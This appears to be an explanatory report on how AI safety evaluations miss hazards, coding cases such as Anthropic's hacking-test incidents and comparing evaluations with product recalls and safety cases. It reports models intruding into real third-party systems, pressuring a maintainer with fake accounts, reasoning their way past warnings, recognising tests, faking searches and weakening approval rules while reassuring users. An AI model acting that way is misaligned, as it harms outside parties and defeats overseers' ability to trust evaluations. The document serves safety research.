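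All four incidents happened during testing, so it is hard to decide what they count against. The research model was for internal use, and the early Opus 4.6 was not the version that customers later received. Neither had a certificate, so both are excluded from the count. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but the tests ran without the protective software that stops users from hacking with its released models. Anthropic later ran the logs of the first three incidents through the filters of one released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The incidents therefore do not show that the released products were unsafe for ordinary customers.

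They do count against the claims about how the models themselves behave. Before each release, Anthropic checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and it acknowledges that these checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. For each released model, the coder should enter "no miss shown" for the product with its safeguards and "gap" for the assessment of the model's behaviour.

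"Gap" is the right label because Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, since the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. But every model faced the same kind of exercise, and Mythos 5 did far worse than the other seven.

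The earlier evaluations had also shown a slight sign of the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the extra training was a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to evidence that people liked the model than to a weak sign of trouble. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. A useful record would list, for each release, the concerns that the developer overruled and its reasons, including for releases that turned out well.

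The explanation for the incidents also changed during the investigation, as often happens with medical devices. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed. If the case had been closed in July, the wrong cause would have been recorded.

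### When a changed verdict is a correction

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This may not be a published correction, because the two estimates cover different models. The February report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, while the August report covered the period to 15 July, by which time Anthropic had stronger ones. "Very low" may therefore have been right in February and out of date by August. To record a correction, the coder needs evidence that the first estimate was wrong for the models it covered. The January incident with an early Opus 4.6 is some evidence of that, though it involved only one run.

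The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the filters would not have revealed this, because the problem was that they were not running. If the filters were on when Anthropic made its assessment and someone later switched them off, the case counts as a later change. If they were never on for contractors, the assessment described a safeguard that contractors did not have. The coder should enter "cannot tell" until the dates are clear, and should not treat all 133 million exchanges as harmful.

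### An estimate just below the threshold

One hazard Anthropic tracks is AI's effect on the speed of AI research. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets its policy's threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

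In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

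In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

To call this a wrong pass, a coder would need to know that the true factor in July was at least two, and the measurements are much too rough for that. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That estimate is also for a date three months after the models in the August report.

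The evidence on the threshold supports only a "possible wrong pass". The case against the company's public wording is stronger, because it left out doubts the company had recorded privately. A kettle maker that measures 99 °C against a limit of 100 °C, using a thermometer accurate only to within 20 degrees, has not shown that the kettle passes.

Later statements do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that it already has. In an early November securities filing that Cotra quotes, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other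 developers speed up.

### Warnings that proved right

METR had criticised Anthropic's treatment of this risk six months earlier. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly well before it was fully automated. It also found that a staff survey used as evidence was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

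METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the report supported it. The warning about the reasoning proved right by November, when METR was estimating a large acceleration at a company that had not fully automated its research. A record of only whether each verdict turned out true would miss this flaw in the reasoning. It needs a separate entry for verdicts that were probably correct but poorly supported, since the same reasoning may fail with the next model.

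Assessments also deserve credit for hazards they stop, but those are harder to find. Axios reports that Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. An assessment could have stopped a hazard here, or the decision could be commercial, since a developer may skip a model that costs too much to run or that a better one will soon replace. Model 2 should be recorded as a stopped hazard only if a safety result was the reason for the decision.

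### The coded cases

| Case | Public safety conclusion beforehand | Did an evaluation cover the problem? | Time to discovery | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Apparently none for the update | No, though some testers had doubts | 2–3 days | Gap |
| Grok's posts on X | None | Not known | Within about 16 hours | Later change |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in hacking tests | System cards, for the released models | No | Up to about 3 months | Gap |
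| Contractor chats without filters | February 2026 risk report | Not known | Up to 11 months | Cannot tell |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | August 2026 risk report | Yes, but imprecisely | 12 weeks | Possible wrong pass |

Problems were discovered sooner when the public could see them. Millions of people could see what ChatGPT and Grok were writing, and the companies reacted within days, while problems inside a developer's own tests and operations lasted for months. The true average time to discovery is longer than the average of the times in the table, which leaves out problems nobody has found yet.

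### What incident databases and reporting duties capture

Two public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public, most of them based on news coverage, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are useful for finding cases and seeing which kinds of harm recur. They are less useful as a substitute for recall records, because their entries start from an event rather than from a model version and a conclusion about its safety. Their totals also rise when journalists pay more attention to AI.

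These databases can catch a chatbot that misbehaves in public, but they would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents, because journalists would have had nothing to report until Anthropic published its findings. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had looked for intrusions only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

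Outside testers do reveal some incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

News coverage can also lose details that a coder needs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's narrower finding concerned progress on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

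Reporting requirements could fill some of the gaps. California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to an authority, but not to the public, so a regulator could eventually calculate figures that outsiders cannot. Because the requirements are limited to serious incidents, they are unlikely to cover an update like GPT-4o's or a doubtful estimate of research speed.

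Much of the record will therefore continue to depend on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic features in three of the five coded cases, partly because it publishes a lot. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A developer that never publishes a safety conclusion will never have to correct one, so it would look perfect in a simple count. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

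### Trying to calculate a rate

GPT-4o seems the easiest model to start with, because OpenAI said it had released five major updates of the model in ChatGPT by May 2025. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI rolled back one update in five. The rate is one version in six when counting the original launch, and probably zero out of one when counting only versions with a public system card.

Even if everyone agreed on the 20%, five updates are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 72%. The 20% figure is also biased upwards, since GPT-4o was included because of its rollback.

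Anthropic's first log search covered 141,006 test runs and found six with intrusions, about one in 23,500. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training logs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found seven runs with intrusions, about one in 69 million. The second rate is some 3,000 times lower, mainly because the later search included so many transcripts in which an intrusion was unlikely. Neither rate measures how often a released model is hazardous. The first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which shows how easily an incident can escape notice.

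A recall rate for AI models is therefore out of reach for now, and a miss rate is further away still. To calculate them, an analyst would need data that developers do not routinely publish:

- **Every release and update.** Each needs a date, a version number and the safety conclusion that covers it. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the list should also say when each conclusion stops applying.
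- **Hazards stopped before release.** The record should show which models a developer held back or changed because of a safety result, and what the result was. Without this, nobody can calculate a miss rate, as with the FDA's device reviews.
- **Fixes to models already in use.** OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy was a change to the model's instructions late on a Sunday night. Had it been enough, there might have been no rollback to record.
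- **Searches that found nothing.** A developer with no known incidents may have checked millions of logs or none. The record should say how many logs it searched, what it looked for and how many known incidents the search managed to find again.

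## Reading pre-deployment evaluations in the light of what product tests miss

Nobody can yet calculate a miss rate for AI models, but an analyst can check whether the evaluations behind a system card share the weaknesses that let dangerous products pass their tests. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested for several of these weaknesses.

### Hazards nobody tested for

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". The company was not tracking this behavior when it released the model, so its evaluations could not have included it.

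Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and would have flagged calculator hacking before release. This was one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, so we can't infer much from it about how many rarer faults the auditor would miss. But unlike a fixed list of tests, the method doesn't require anyone to think of the hazard first.

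An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing even when it covers the right subject. Many safety tests grade only what a model writes. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software tools, may write a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule in a company file. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the files. In its 157 scenarios, a simulated office worker typically asks for some harmless edits and later for a dangerous one. Across nine models, the agent left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of the graded cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often office agents go wrong. They do show that grading only the replies misses a large class of hazards.

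### Prompts and tools unlike real use

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but left out the alerts that confused real crews. AI developers have a similar problem when they test a new model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful for stress testing but are a poor guide to how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's difficult prompts with their own method of replaying ordinary conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Individual forecasts can still be several times too low,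 because some kinds of misbehaviour are so much more common than others that the correlation can stay high despite errors of that size.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was again for calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real ChatGPT, not from outdated conversations. With an exact copy of the software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

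Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools depend on files, databases and websites that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these aids. A more capable judge or a more capable model under test might still spot the difference.

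### Failures too rare for the test

The power-bank calculation works for AI models too, with (1 − p)ⁿ as the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that has no failures in 3,000 trials could still fail about once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

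| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be anywhere below the bound, including zero. How much a given rate matters depends on the harm. A developer might tolerate 1,000 rude replies a day, but not 1,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent.

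The calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from the prompts people will send, which test prompts rarely are. If someone writes 30 basic requests and rewords each one 100 times, the test has 3,000 prompts but may contain little more information than 30. With 30 independent trials, the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

Running the same prompts again does not solve this. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 makes a model fail half the time, and that the others never cause a failure. A test of 3,000 random prompts has a 14% chance of finding a failure. Running each of those prompts ten times raises the chance to only 26%, because the sample probably contains no prompt that causes failures. Using those 30,000 runs on different prompts raises it to 78%.

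Real prompts are not independent of one another either. In this example, a million random uses a day would produce about 50 failures. But if someone posted the dangerous prompt online and it grew to 1% of all use, the model would fail about 5,000 times a day. Power banks differ in this respect, because reading about a fire in one does not make the reader's own more likely to catch fire.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

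In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how likely each prompt was to cause one. A language model picks its words by probability, so a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers can calculate the chance of a specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the model to give it.

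They then look at how the riskiest prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. The method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, which gives 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test:

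log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here *p* is the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* come from the fit.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was that accurate 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

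A developer can learn of a failure from a forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten, even when a pass-or-fail test would not have shown it. The larger uncertainty is whether the pattern holds at the scale of real use. The study extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and it drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. A model used a million times a day receives more than 100,000 times as many prompts in a year as a test of 3,000 prompts contains, and users will invent new kinds of request.

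Replaying real conversations has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Testers can also search for prompts that make the model fail, much as battery laboratories drive a nail through a cell to make it fail. Jones and colleagues caution that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because the testers used the wrong kind of attack.

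### Changes after the test

The change that mattered in the Jiangxi factory's battery cells involved a thin film. In an AI system, the change that matters may involve the model, the tools it can use or the filters around it. Bisconti and colleagues ran some of their models inside different agent software to see how much the tools mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 left files unsafe in 24.4% of cases in Anthropic's Claude Code, close to its 20.5% in the researchers' own setup. GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8% in one version of OpenAI's Codex, but some of that apparent safety was inaction, since it also carried out fewer of the harmless edits. A safety conclusion that names only the model therefore leaves out part of what the evaluators tested, much as a certificate for a battery cell does not cover the charger.

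Failure rates can drift even when the model's name stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI's standing instructions to the models and users' requests both changed during these periods, so the study cannot separate the causes. Whatever the cause, a rate measured before release and reported in a system card describes the model's first weeks in use better than its sixth month.

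### Results carried over from an earlier model

In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind applies one model's results to later ones. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company sets an alert threshold for each dangerous ability and assumes that if a model stays below it, models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the dangerous level either. The FDA's 510(k) route is similar, but it requires a device maker to compare its new product with the old one, whereas DeepMind's approach only requires that the new model be developed before the next scheduled test. Whether that is safe depends on how much margin the threshold leaves and how fast models improve.

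Carrying results over from one model to the next works better than one might expect for everyday misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues made a second set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 by assuming that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. Overall, their replays did no better than this assumption. The replays did better mainly in categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the assumption in 8 of those 11. Old results are therefore least reliable for the hazards that a new model introduces.

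More severe behaviour can vary widely between models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for eight models, all running without their cybersecurity filters.

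| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Anyone who had applied GPT-5.5's clean result to GPT-6 Astra would have been badly wrong. Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher in longer runs, because it often ran out of room to continue. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

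### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often detect a test from its wording, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from a handful of signals. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

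The ranking is less certain than the general finding. Changing the wording of the questions could move a score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models. All the models also tended to classify conversations with Claude as real, regardless of who had written the prompts.

OpenAI's evaluations were even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the evaluations were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use. On the study's three measures of test awareness, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

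These figures show what a model can work out when asked, but not whether it thinks about this while working or acts on it. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

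Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of an evaluation's scenarios, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 1%.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about being tested is not a reliable correction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that signals inside six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones to some degree, whatever the models wrote. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining to give a verdict, like writing "cannot tell" on a recall form, is more useful than a pass that nobody can interpret.

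### A model that knew better and attacked anyway

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats everything around it as simulated. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

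To find out whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue the task with simulated tools and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

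After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models, all made by Anthropic.

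Mythos 5's reasons for believing it was in a simulation were also poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, but a human programmer who uses an AI coding assistant could have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, and every one supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge that they don't know enough about the model's training to establish the cause.

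This affects how much weight different evaluations deserve. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do 50 steps into a difficult task. A model's statement that it thought it was in a simulation is also a weak excuse for bad behaviour, and UK AISI advises evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence anyway.

The low rates for Anthropic's later models in the 100 exercises are harder to interpret, because these models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, although it identified a test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later models may be better behaved or better at noticing tests, and the researchers could not determine which.

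### Where the comparison with products breaks down

Every copy of a released model is identical, so testers need not worry about a badly made batch. A developer also cannot send in a specially built "golden sample" if the tested version is the one users will get. This is an advantage for AI evaluation, because a sound result for one copy holds for all copies used in the same way. But a missed fault is also in every copy from the first day, as Waymo found with its cars.

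A kettle works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test only because engineers wrote software for that purpose, and investigators could look for the software and the people who ordered it. An AI model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 model began reasoning about how it was being tested after training that was meant only to improve its abilities. A model's test results may therefore be misleading even if an auditor finds no one who set out to cheat.

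With AI, unlike most products, an ability can itself be the hazard. A low score on a test of such an ability may mean that the model lacks it, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed. If a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to do harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's exercises, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, not the harm it would do. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that developers are deliberately working on some of the abilities that would undermine a claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, because the same abilities make a model more useful.

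The main advantage of AI evaluation is that tests are easy to repeat. Air accident investigators could not put the Lion Air crew back in the cockpit, change one alert and see what happened, but UK AISI could do almost exactly that with Mythos 5, many times over. Old records are also easy to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts that began with a quick scan for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged.

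Developers can also check their forecasts against real use, which product laboratories seldom can. OpenAI's researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, then used the same automated graders on real conversations. Outsiders can do a rougher version of this with public chats. Using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right 63.9% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave less. They suggest that developers publish both the forecasts and the later results in system cards. Readers could then judge how well an evaluation had worked even when nothing had gone badly wrong, which recall records do not allow.

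## Writing and reviewing a safety case when the evidence can miss hazards

A safety case sets out the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, so that others can challenge it. Nuclear engineers were writing safety cases in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Other industries took them up after disasters such as the chemical release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, safety researcher Drew Rae explains that regulators have limited knowledge, staff and access, so they made companies responsible for showing that a system was safe.

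### The parts of a safety case

Many AI safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In the invented example below, a pharmacy chain wants to add a chatbot to its app.

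| Part | The pharmacy's safety case |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about doses |
| Setting | Version 4, in the chain's app, for adults asking about medicines sold without a prescription |
| First sub-claim | The model recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these conversations |
| Evidence for it | No dangerous dose in 3,000 test conversations |
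| Second sub-claim | A filter blocks at least nine in ten dangerous doses |
| Evidence for it | The filter blocked 950 of 1,000 dangerous doses that engineers inserted into replies |
| Argument | 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 |
| Assumptions | The test questions resemble customers' questions, the filter is always on, and the filter works equally well on the model's real mistakes |
| Doubts that would defeat the claim | Parents ask about children's doses, the supplier changes the model, or foreign brand names confuse both the model and the filter |

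Safety engineers call such doubts "defeaters". Both tests in this example could be accurate and the main claim still wrong. If all the model's dangerous answers involve foreign brand names that the filter doesn't recognise, the filter blocks none of those answers. The true rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000, ten times what the pharmacy claims.

Writers are tempted to leave out the argument because the evidence seems sufficient without it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety case that gives evidence but no argument for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. For the pharmacy, the missing argument would be the reason to think that the 3,000 test questions resemble what customers will ask. Reviewers are unlikely to question that reasoning if it isn't written down.

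### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls this the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

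The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, proper skill and care would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss. A coder would therefore record a wrong pass, because the safety case was meant to find such hazards.

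The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those years were evidence that Nimrods did not often catch fire, but a clean record sets only a loose limit on how often a rare failure happens. The Nimrod's record also included earlier incidents that should have served as warnings. Having an independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not help, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure.

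### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method is at fault because it invites confirmation bias. A team that has to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read ambiguous evidence the same way. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists another of her complaints, that teams often write the argument after finishing the design, when changing it is expensive. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she told a workshop that engineers should use hazard analysis to find problems rather than to prove a system safe.

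In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required procedure avoids the bias because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator. But a required procedure can also have gaps, as the FAA guidance behind Boeing's assumptions did. There is also little agreement yet on what procedure to require for advanced AI.

Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak because regulators tend to demand safety cases where the work is dangerous, so more accidents would be likely there even if safety cases helped.

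Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe "probative blindness", in which a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them good reason to be. This can happen even when the author of the safety case is unbiased. Suppose the pharmacy's staff ask the chatbot whether it would ever recommend a dangerous dose. A dangerous chatbot will probably say no, just as a safe one will, so adding the answer to the safety case gives readers no evidence about whether the chatbot is safe.

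Defenders accept part of this criticism. Habli and colleagues, whose research group at the University of York did much to develop the modern safety case, agree that confirmation bias is a credible concern. But they reject the idea that safety cases are only written at the end of development, since the early research already called for engineers to start them during design and maintain them throughout a system's life. Rae adds that every safety activity involves an unstated claim that the system is becoming safer. Stating that claim openly lets a regulator check it.

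This reply works only if the regulator checks critically instead of adopting the company's point of view. In the same mailing-list thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the FAA do not suffer badly from it. The 737 MAX crashes, which began four years later, make that example less reassuring, but they do not prove that confirmation bias was the cause.

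Neither supporters nor critics have good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues found almost no systematic research on the question. Supporters describe projects that went well, and critics point to accidents such as the Nimrod fire. Like studies that start from a list of recalls, these examples lack a comparison group. Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances. Rae respects their scepticism but points out that their research group depends on safety cases continuing to exist.

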